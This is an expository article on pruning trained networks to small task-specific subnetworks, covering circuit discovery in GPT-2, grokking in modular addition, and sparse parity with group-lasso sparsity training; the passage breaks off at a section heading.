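# Pruning Trained Networks to Small Task-Specific Subnetworks

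## What a subnetwork is and how pruning finds one

Pruning means removing parts of a trained neural network. A network is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Most trained networks have more weights than they need, and engineers prune them to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computation a trained network performs, prune to find the few parts of a network that can do a narrow task without the rest. A narrow task is one well-defined behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark correctly. The parts left active form a subnetwork. If it is small enough, a person may be able to work out how it does the task.

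Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers, removed the connections that mattered least and trained the remaining ones again, which left 9 to 13 times fewer connections at the same accuracy. When people tried training such small networks from the start, the networks learned slowly and badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset each remaining weight to its value before training, and trained again. Subnetworks with 10–20% of the original weights, or fewer, then matched the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The same subnetworks did far worse when they started from new random weights. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a dense network contains, before any training, a "winning ticket",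 which is a subnetwork whose starting weights happen to let it learn the task in isolation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, count many later works in support of the hypothesis but list efficiency and scalability as open problems. The hypothesis is about what a subnetwork can learn from its initial weights, and doesn't imply anything about which parts of the finished network do which job.

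### Nodes, edges and masks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention heads first carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a bank of neurons, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers have done much of this work on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads (144 in total) and an MLP with 3,072 hidden neurons.

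A node is whatever component a researcher decides to treat as a unit: a neuron, a head, a whole MLP. Edges come from the way the residual stream works. Since every component adds its output to the stream, each later component receives the sum of everything before it, and one can write that sum out term by term:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the input, $y_j$ is the output of component $j$, and $f_i$ is the computation that component $i$ performs. Each term in the sum is an edge, a connection from $j$ to $i$. A mask defines a subnetwork with a list of on/off switches, one per node or one per edge. A circuit is a subnetwork proposed as an explanation of how the model does the task.

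Studies define nodes and edges at different levels of detail, so their counts are not directly comparable. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so keeping 1% of edges is very different from keeping 1% of neurons. A circuit with few edges can also include attention heads and MLPs that keep all their weights.

### What it means to switch a part off

Researchers call switching a part off ablation, and they have to decide what to put in its place. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI), and the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. A few heads late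 in the model, which the paper calls Name Mover Heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it towards the output. Suppose a researcher wants to ablate one of these heads.

- **Zero ablation** replaces its output with zeros. Nothing of the head's contribution stays in place. The signal for Mary goes, but so does whatever the head adds on every prompt, for example the information that a name should come next. Later components may depend on that constant part, and the model can then fail for reasons that have nothing to do with Mary and John.
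- **Mean ablation** replaces the output with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. The average keeps "a name comes next" and loses which name. They did not average over the IOI sentences themselves, because all of those repeat a name and the average would have kept the fact of the repetition.
- **Resample ablation** runs the model on one different prompt, say the same sentence with Alice, Tom and Ben, and pastes in the head's output from that run. Whatever the two prompts have in common stays in place, grammar included. The head now also supplies specific and wrong information, about people who are not in the sentence.

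Applying any of these to a node changes the output that every later component receives, while applying it to an edge changes that output for only one of them.

These choices change the results. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI has 26 heads. With everything outside it mean-ablated, it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is the gap between the scores for Mary and John. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other settings. When they ablated edges instead of nodes, the median recovery rose well above 100%, so the circuit's logit difference was usually larger than the full model's. Resample ablation gave lower recovery than mean ablation.

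They also have a case in which the correct circuit is known, because the transformer was compiled from a program rather than trained. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the edge looks useless, but zero ablation removes them and the program breaks. Whether the edge is part of the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task, and the researcher's choice of ablation settles that, intentionally or not.

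### Two ways to choose the mask

The simpler way is to score every part and remove the lowest scorers. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, take a group $g$ of weights, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron, and define its ablation score as the change in the loss when the group goes:

$$s_g = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta) - L(\theta^*_g)]\,\big|$$

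$L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, computed here on the narrow task only. $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta^*_g$ for the weights after the ablation of $g$. The trouble is cost, since every group needs its own round of test runs. An attribution score estimates the same quantity from the gradient:

$$\hat{s}_g = \Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\cdot(\theta^*_g - \theta)\Big|$$

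The gradient $\partial L/\partial\theta$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it by the change that ablation would make to each weight, then summing over the group, gives a linear estimate of how much ablating the group would increase the loss. The same gradient can be used for every group. The estimate is good if the loss changes at a steady rate all the way to the ablated value, and can be poor otherwise.

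Both scores measure each part's importance while all the others are present, so they can underrate parts that can replace one another. Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads at once and expected performance on the task to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. A ranking can therefore make both the movers and these backup heads look dispensable or nearly so, because each group is scored with the other present.

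The other way is to learn the whole mask at once. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues froze the model's weights and gave every edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1. At $z=1$ the edge carries its normal activation. At $z=0$ it carries the activation from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version with a different correct answer. In between, it carries a mixture of the two. Gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains weights, adjusts only the $z$ values. It minimises the sum of the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's (a measure of mismatch that is zero when they agree exactly) and a penalty that pushes the number of edges kept down to a target. At the end, each $z$ is rounded to 0 or 1.

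Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two scoring methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates, with about 96.6% of the edges removed. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, took more than five hours and reached a divergence of 0.92. EAP, which uses attribution scores, took 21 seconds and reached 3.47. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and reached 0.25. A coin toss between the two names would give 0.69, so neither scoring method had found a usable circuit at that size. Even with 98.8% of the edges removed, Edge Pruning matched the circuit that ACDC found at 96.8%, which has more than 2.65 times as many edges.

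Pruning found small circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, for true-or-false puzzles such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt contained worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Neither circuit can run by itself as a small program. The nodes at either end of a surviving edge keep all their weights, and the full model still has to run on the corrupted prompt to produce activations for the closed edges.

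Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, put the masks on nodes instead, at several levels together: whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads, single neurons. Closing a block closes everything inside it. The approach needs much less memory (about 6 GB for GPT-2 small, against 33 GB for Edge Pruning in their comparison), because it does not have to store every intermediate activation. On IOI they report:

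| Method | Heads kept, of 144 | KL divergence from the model | Logit difference (full model: 3.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 116 | 2.447 | −0.181 |
| Edge Pruning | 41 | 0.360 | 3.210 |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 21 | 0.600 | 3.203 |

Node pruning halves the number of heads and keeps the preference for the right name, but its predictions overall differ more from the model's than Edge Pruning's do. The circuit also keeps all 12 MLP blocks, with about two thirds of their hidden neurons. On a different task, predicting a plausible end year for a war, pruning could remove seven of the 12 MLP blocks with a divergence of only 0.006.

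### "Without loss", and on which inputs

Papers often describe a subnetwork as doing the task without loss, which always means within some tolerance. Haider and colleagues state theirs explicitly by defining the goal as the smallest subnetwork whose loss is at most the full model's loss plus $\epsilon$. In practice, the weight on the size penalty determines how much error is allowed in the search, and a different weight gives a different circuit.

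How closely a subnetwork appears to match the full model also depends on the measure. CodeLlama's 1,041-edge circuit gives the same answer as the model on only 90% of the puzzles, though its accuracy is less than three points lower. The accuracy gap is small because the circuit also solves some puzzles that the model gets wrong, which partly offsets its new errors. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit reproduces the model's logit difference fairly well on average but badly on many individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

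A circuit also depends on the set of inputs used to define the task. A circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) is specific to certain sentence templates, and it may no longer match the model after a change that a human reader would barely notice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit with 5% of GPT-2's edges, found on sentences about two people. Its agreement with the model scored 0.07 on such sentences, which is already poor, and −0.62 on sentences about three people.

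### Three claims

Suppose that a subnetwork does perform its task, within a fair tolerance and on a sensible set of inputs. Three different claims are then in the air, and papers often run them together:

(a) A small subnetwork is sufficient for the task.

(b) The original model uses that subnetwork when it performs the task.

(c) The whole model is a collection of such subnetworks.

A circuit is sufficient if it performs the task when everything outside it is ablated. It is necessary if removing it, with the rest of the model intact, destroys the task. It is faithful if it performs the task the same way the original model does, as (b) requires. Many papers, including those on Edge Pruning and IOI, use "faithfulness" to mean that the circuit's outputs match the model's, but this establishes only sufficiency. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit could reproduce the model's outputs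 perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A search that finds only one of them has found a sufficient circuit but missed half of what the model does. Removing that circuit would not destroy the task, so it would also fail a test of necessity even though the model uses it. They therefore proposed a harder test, completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. Their 26 heads passed when they removed parts at random, but when they searched for the most damaging removals, they found sets that opened a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

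Two circuits for the same task can also differ. Wang and colleagues give an important role to four heads in the middle of GPT-2 that steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Haider and colleagues' 21-head circuit contains no heads from the second layer to the ninth, where those four are. The ablation may be responsible. If the corrupted prompt repeats a name at the same place in the sentence, information about that place survives, and the heads that supply it will seem unnecessary. Both circuits recover most of the model's preference for the right name, so that result alone can't show which one describes GPT-2.

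The methods described so far leave the weights unchanged, so researchers can at least ask whether the model was already using the subnetwork they found. Even with frozen weights, pruning is a powerful search that can find working subnetworks among random weights. Many of the smallest subnetworks come from methods that do change the weights. Recovery training trains the network further after a cut to regain lost performance. Sparsity training penalises the number of active parts, so the network learns to use fewer of them. Either method can turn a network that resists pruning into one that prunes well, but it can also create the subnetwork that pruning then finds. In that case, (a) is true of the retrained network, but (b) may be false of the original.

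Claim (c) is the assumption under test. Much interpretability research depends on it, since explaining one behaviour at a time adds up to an explanation of the model only if the model is made of such pieces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's working picture, in which different parts of a network learn different steps of an algorithm. It also warns that networks do not divide naturally into neurons or heads. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network represents more features than it has neurons (superposition). Establishing (b) for a hundred tasks would not be enough to establish (c), because the hundred circuits might overlap so heavily that each explains little on its own, or they might leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained.

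Michaud and colleagues describe two possible sources of a model's generality. If it comes from many separate, task-specific circuits, it should be possible in principle to extract the relevant ones and get a competent specialist. If it comes from a single algorithm that every task uses, a specialist as strong as the general model may need most of the general model.

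## A compact algorithm alongside memorised answers in modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 70 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task and worked out what the finished network computes. Without changing any weights, they then looked for the same computation in copies saved earlier in training, when the network's accuracy on new sums was still low.

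The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. It takes two numbers and an equals sign as input and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest as a test set. They trained for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

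The network soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers use the term "grokking" for this abrupt generalisation long after a network has fit its training data.

### How the network adds

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a full turn brings the angle back to its start, just as adding 113 brings a number back to itself. The embedding (the weights that turn each input into a vector) supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention heads and the MLP combine them with an identity from school trigonometry:

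$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and its counterpart for the sine, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles of the two inputs. The output weights then score every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so all the terms peak together at the right answer.

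The network in the main experiment uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 70 again, where the right answer is 7, and give the five equal strength (in the real network the strengths differ somewhat). The scores for the right answer and three wrong ones are:

| Frequency | c = 7 | c = 8 | c = 15 | c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
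| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

With frequency 14 alone, 15 would score almost the same as the correct answer, 7 (0.998 against 1). Frequency 35 separates the two. With all the frequencies combined, the strongest wrong answer is 23, which scores barely half as much as 7.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. The matrix from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at these five frequencies, and a sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raises the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowers it by 70%. The five frequencies are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task. The intermediate steps are also visible in the weights, which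 is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs would be.

Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights.

### Finding the algorithm before test accuracy rose

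Nanda and colleagues next tested how well earlier copies of the network performed with only those five frequencies. They took the logits for all 12,769 pairs and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of regular waves. Then they filtered the waves in two ways.

The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies and a constant term. If it is low, the compact algorithm works on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones should do them little harm. A rising excluded loss therefore means the network has come to depend on the algorithm even for sums it had memorised.

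| Epochs | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | stays high | falls | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The algorithm developed for about 8,000 epochs without any visible improvement in the network's test loss. Filtering the outputs down to the key frequencies also improved accuracy during training, so the network could already do better than its unfiltered outputs showed, and the memorised part was interfering.

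At epoch 1,400 the network was not yet using the key frequencies, so further training had to build the compact algorithm. By epoch 9,400 the algorithm was largely in place, and the rest of training mostly removed the memorised answers. Someone who compared only the network at epoch 1,400 with the finished one could not have told whether the later training built the algorithm or uncovered one that was already there.

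The method has two limits. First, Nanda and colleagues needed to know what to look for, and they took the key frequencies from the finished network. They also tried computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest, which gave broadly similar curves without that knowledge, but a researcher would still have to think of looking at frequencies. Second, the filter works on a complete table of outputs and doesn't produce a smaller network that anyone could run.

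Yang (2026) points out in *Where Grokking Happens* that the two losses also do not show which parts of the network changed. Yang trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 47 and compared each one just before and just after it generalised. In all 12 runs, the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs each contributed more to correct test answers after generalisation, with average increases of between 0.85 and 1.01 bits per example. One recent theory had predicted that the MLPs memorise first and attention then takes over, but Yang found that attention contributed more than the MLPs to the training answers even at the memorisation stage. On this account, grokking recodes a circuit that already runs through the whole network. The memorised answers and the algorithm would then be two computations in largely the same parts, which would make it hard to prune one without the other.

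### Why the memorised answers fade

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer an explanation of the removal. With weight decay, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error of the predictions, $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Once the network gets all the training pairs right, it can still lower $L_{\text{pred}}$ by making the right logits larger, which takes larger weights. The second term pushes the weights down. A circuit that produces the same logits from smaller weights is more efficient, and shifting weight to it from a less efficient circuit lowers the total loss. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the efficient circuit and weakens the other, even though both give perfect answers on the training pairs.

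The algorithm is more efficient than memorisation if there is enough data. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional pair, while the algorithm handles new pairs without any more. The algorithm also forms more slowly, so the network memorises first. If this is right, there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising takes less weight than the algorithm.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and found that the weight needed for a given logit grew with the size of the dataset. In networks that used the algorithm, it stayed the same. They also took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a threshold subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The threshold was the same for different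 strengths of weight decay, as they had predicted. Ungrokking is their most convincing result, because the networks saw no new examples that might have overwritten the algorithm. They also looked for networks near the threshold that would settle at middling accuracy, and found at least 6 clear cases in 200 runs. This is weaker support, since the theory allowed for such cases but didn't require them.

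Later work supports the account's description of what weight decay does. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved under fairly general conditions that training with very small weight decay first fits the data quickly, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit as an explanation of grokking.

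But networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledged. They suspected that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation (a penalty or restriction that discourages overfitting). *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) suggests that such runs fail because rounding errors in the step that turns logits into probabilities can stop learning too early. With those errors prevented, networks grokked on the usual tasks without regularisation. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights grew overall, so shrinking weights can't be essential.

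Newer experiments also complicate the account of when the cleanup happens. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds that, in networks learning addition modulo 31, the circuit becomes concentrated during the long delay before generalisation and changes little afterwards. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports compression after grokking on a bracket-matching task and attributes it to weight decay. Switching off the decay at that point lowered accuracy by only 0.009. The algorithm evidently doesn't need continued decay to survive, but an experiment that starts after grokking can't show what the network needed in order to learn it.

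### A sparse subnetwork takes over from a dense one

In modular addition the compact object is a set of frequencies, but in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found one made of neurons in networks trained on sparse parity. The input in this task is 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them, at fixed positions that the network must learn. The networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and were trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay. They also grokked.

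At each stage of training, Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed the smallest for as long as the network's predictions stayed exactly the same. This is frozen-weight pruning with no tolerance for error. The remaining subnetwork was orders of magnitude larger before the network generalised than after, when it had six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. Giving each combination of three bits its own neuron takes eight neurons, and they also worked out a construction with six, so they suspect that the networks implement something of this kind. A solution with four neurons also exists, but training never produced it.

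The small subnetwork probably did not exist in working form from the start. Its neurons had about the same average weight norm as the others until shortly before the transition, when their norms grew rapidly and those of the rest slowly decayed. Merrill and colleagues describe the sparse subnetwork as largely inactive during memorisation. They also ran its neurons alone at earlier stages, but they measured agreement with the full network, which was then at chance on the test set. A subnetwork that already computed parity would have agreed with the full network only about half the time, so this check could not have revealed a hidden solution as the restricted loss does.

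A transformer trained on modular addition does better than chance on unseen pairs even before it groks, so it has not only memorised answers. Its accuracy at that stage matches what one would expect if the only rule it had learned was that $a+b$ equals $b+a$.

Pruning can sometimes separate memorisation from generalisation in modular addition as well. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on this task after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, the networks memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all the test pairs right. Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly its weights concentrated on a few frequencies. When they removed the low scorers first, accuracy on the corrupted pairs fell and test accuracy stayed high. Removing the high scorers first had the opposite effect. The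 trained networks therefore contained a generalising subnetwork and a memorising one in different neurons. Pruning alone could separate them, but the researchers needed the frequency score to know which neurons to remove. With weight decay, most of the memorising neurons turned into generalising ones during training.

### One task, and frequencies instead of neurons

These networks learn a single task, so the compact algorithm competes only with memorised answers to that task. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, often for the same sentence. Varma and colleagues expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning, without the clear gap between two groups that makes grokking abrupt. Networks that learn even a few tasks pose a further problem, because the tasks can share parts of the network.

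The addition network is also compact only in the sense that it uses few frequencies. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each mostly follow a single frequency, and 44 of those follow frequency 14. Someone who searched for a small circuit by deleting neurons would have found most of them in use. Weight decay does not generally favour solutions with few parts. In an example from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), three weights must add up to 3, and weight decay moves them towards 1, 1 and 1, where the sum of squares is 3, and away from 3, 0 and 0, where it is 9. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which does favour zeros, none of their networks grokked. They speculate that the penalty pushed the network towards few neurons, while the algorithm needs the work spread across many. A penalty that encourages sparse weights may therefore prevent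 a network from learning an algorithm that uses few frequencies.

The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency, which would be 56 for modulo 113. With an embedding or more layers, the number drops sharply and grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Some networks average the two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles, which earlier researchers had taken for a different method. McCracken and colleagues show that both are versions of one scheme, in which each neuron responds to a set of numbers that includes the right answer, and combining many such sets identifies the answer.

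Even the choice to count frequencies is specific to addition. Networks that learn multiplication modulo 113 appeared to use all frequencies, and researchers took this as a sign of a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those researchers had used the wrong transform. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the same kind of network uses only a few frequencies. A network that looks dense may therefore still have a compact description that researchers haven't tried.

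## A parity network before and after sparsity training

The networks in the last section each learned a single task. Pruning a network that has learned several tasks down to one means removing parts of working computations. Michaud and colleagues built a small version of this problem to find out whether a general model can be turned into a narrow one. They trained networks on eight related tasks and tried to keep one while removing another, then moved on to a digit classifier and a Llama language model.

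### The task

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Merrill and colleagues trained their networks on sparse parity, a task where the answer is the parity of a few bits whose positions the network has to find. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) proposed the task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* as a test case for how networks learn. Near misses give no hint of the right positions, because a guess that gets all but one of them right still agrees with the correct answer only half the time.

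Compositional multitask sparse parity combines several sparse parity problems in one bit string. The first $m$ bits are control bits, one for each subtask, and the remaining $n$ are task bits. Each subtask has $k$ task bits that no other subtask uses. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of that subtask's task bits. If several are on, the answer is the parity of all the task bits belonging to those subtasks. Michaud and colleagues write {0} for the subtask with only control bit 0 on, and {0,1,2} for the composite subtask with the first three on.

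The pruning experiments use 6 control bits, 18 task bits and 3 bits per subtask, so every task bit belongs to exactly one subtask. A subtask's bits can be anywhere among the 18, but suppose that they are in order and take this string:

`111000 101 110 010 011 100 111`

The control bits 111000 select {0,1,2}, whose nine bits are 101, 110 and 010. These contain five ones, an odd number, so the answer is 1. The last nine bits don't affect it. Taking the parity of each triple first gives 0, 0 and 1, whose parity is also 1. With the control bits 100000, only 101 would count, and the answer would be 0. With 000111, the last three triples would count. They contain six ones, so the answer would also be 0.

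The training data had eight subtasks in two families. One family was {0}, {1}, {2} and {0,1,2}, and the other was {3}, {4}, {5} and {3,4,5}. The networks had two hidden layers of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

A network built by hand can solve all eight subtasks with very few neurons. If $s$ is the number of ones in a triple, three neurons are enough for its parity:

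$$\text{parity}(s) = \text{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2)$$

For two ones this gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and for three ones 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If the triple's control bit is off, subtracting 3 from the input of all three neurons keeps them at zero. Six triples need 18 neurons in the first layer. The second layer adds the six results and applies the same formula with three more neurons, for a total of 21. The composite subtask {0,1,2} needs 12 of them, nine in the first layer and all three in the second. The other composite subtask, {3,4,5}, needs the other nine first-layer neurons and the same three second-layer neurons.

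### Pruning the trained network

Michaud and colleagues drew the connections of a trained network and found them dense, with no obvious structure. They then tried to prune the network for {0,1,2}. They estimated each hidden neuron's ablation score from 2,000 samples of that task and removed neurons starting with the lowest score, but accuracy on the task fell quickly.

Next they trained the network for 1,000 steps after each cut, on {0,1,2} alone, with 5,000 samples per step. This recovery training restored performance at sparsity levels where the network had failed without it.

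Michaud and colleagues also tested {3,4,5}, the subtask they wanted the network to lose. They pruned as much as they could while recovery training still brought {0,1,2} back to 98% accuracy. Even then, a little more training could often restore some performance on {3,4,5}. They call such subtasks entangled.

The result varied a lot between networks. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds at each of five widths. In some networks, pruning as hard as possible for {0,1,2} permanently removed {3,4,5}, and in others it did not. They plot a curve for each network but give no count, so we can't make "often" more exact. The variation means entanglement depends on more than the task. Two networks can learn the same eight subtasks from the same kind of data, and pruning can separate the two families in only one of them.

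### Why a working computation can resist pruning

One reason is that the computation may be spread over many neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained these networks without regularisation, so the loss depended only on the answers. A network that used 100 neurons had the same loss as one that produced the same answers with ten.

Suppose a network must output 1 when its input is 1, and $n$ neurons contribute equally to that output. Each neuron's input and output weights are both $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it contributes $1/n$. With ten neurons, removing any one lowers the output only to 0.9. All ten therefore have the same low ablation score, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them. Removing five halves the output. The scores don't show this, for the same reason that they can underrate GPT-2's Name Mover Heads. Recovery training can easily correct the loss, since the five remaining neurons only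 have to double their contributions.

The other reason is that tasks can share neurons. Michaud and colleagues computed each neuron's ablation score separately for every subtask, and some neurons scored high on most subtasks, including ones from both families. If a neuron is necessary for {0,1,2}, pruning has to keep it, which also keeps whatever it contributes to {3,4,5}.

A common explanation for shared neurons is superposition. A network with more features than neurons can give each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Three features can fit into two neurons if they point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

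$$(1,\,0),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

When only the first feature is active, the activity along each of the other two features' directions is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The three features therefore don't interfere with each other as long as they are rarely active together. But no neuron represents only one feature. Removing the second neuron leaves the first feature intact but makes the other two indistinguishable. In the parity data, the control bits of the two families are never on together, so a network could use the same neurons for both with little interference.

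Two tasks can also share neurons because both need the same step. Both composite subtasks end by taking the parity of three values, and in the 21-neuron network the same three neurons do this for both. Any pruning that keeps {0,1,2} in that network must therefore also keep the last step of {3,4,5}. Michaud and colleagues didn't determine whether their shared neurons come from superposition or from this kind of reuse. They also acknowledge that their pruning method is simple and that a more sophisticated one might be better at keeping some skills while removing others.

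### A penalty on whole neurons

If the loss is indifferent to how many neurons do the work, one remedy is to change the loss. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on {0,1,2} while minimising

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

The second term is the group lasso, with strength $\lambda$. Each group $g$ holds all the weights of one neuron. The penalty is the sum of the groups' Euclidean norms, where a group's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The method comes from linear regression, and *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used it to remove whole neurons.

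The penalty grows with the number of neurons because it takes the square root of each group's summed squared weights before adding the groups together. In the example with $n$ neurons, each group has two weights of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so its length is $\sqrt{2/n}$ and the total penalty is $n\sqrt{2/n} = \sqrt{2n}$. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is $n \cdot 2/n = 2$ for any $n$.

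| Neurons sharing the work | Sum of squared weights | Group lasso penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.47 |
| 100 | 2 | 14.14 |

All three networks give the same output, but only the group lasso favors computing it with one neuron. The group lasso also pulls on a neuron's weights with the same force until they are close to zero, whereas weight decay pulls less on a weight as it shrinks. A neuron remains only if losing it would raise the error enough to balance the group lasso's pull.

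The weight decay penalty can still depend on the number of neurons. According to *PathProx* (2022), training a ReLU network with weight decay has the same solutions as training it with a different penalty, the sum over all neurons of the length of the input weights times the length of the output weights. In the example each product is $1/n$, so the sum is 1 for any $n$. The tie arises because all the neurons do the same thing. If the output must instead be $x_1 + x_2$, where neither input is ever negative, one neuron can add them with a sum of squared weights of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83, while two neurons that handle one input each need at least 4.

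*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites many works that found that weight decay favors using fewer neurons. For example, Merrill and colleagues' sparse parity networks came to rely on a handful of neurons, and did so again with weight decay ten times weaker. So the claim that nothing rewards using few neurons is true of Michaud and colleagues' networks before the penalty, but not of trained networks in general.

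### After the group lasso

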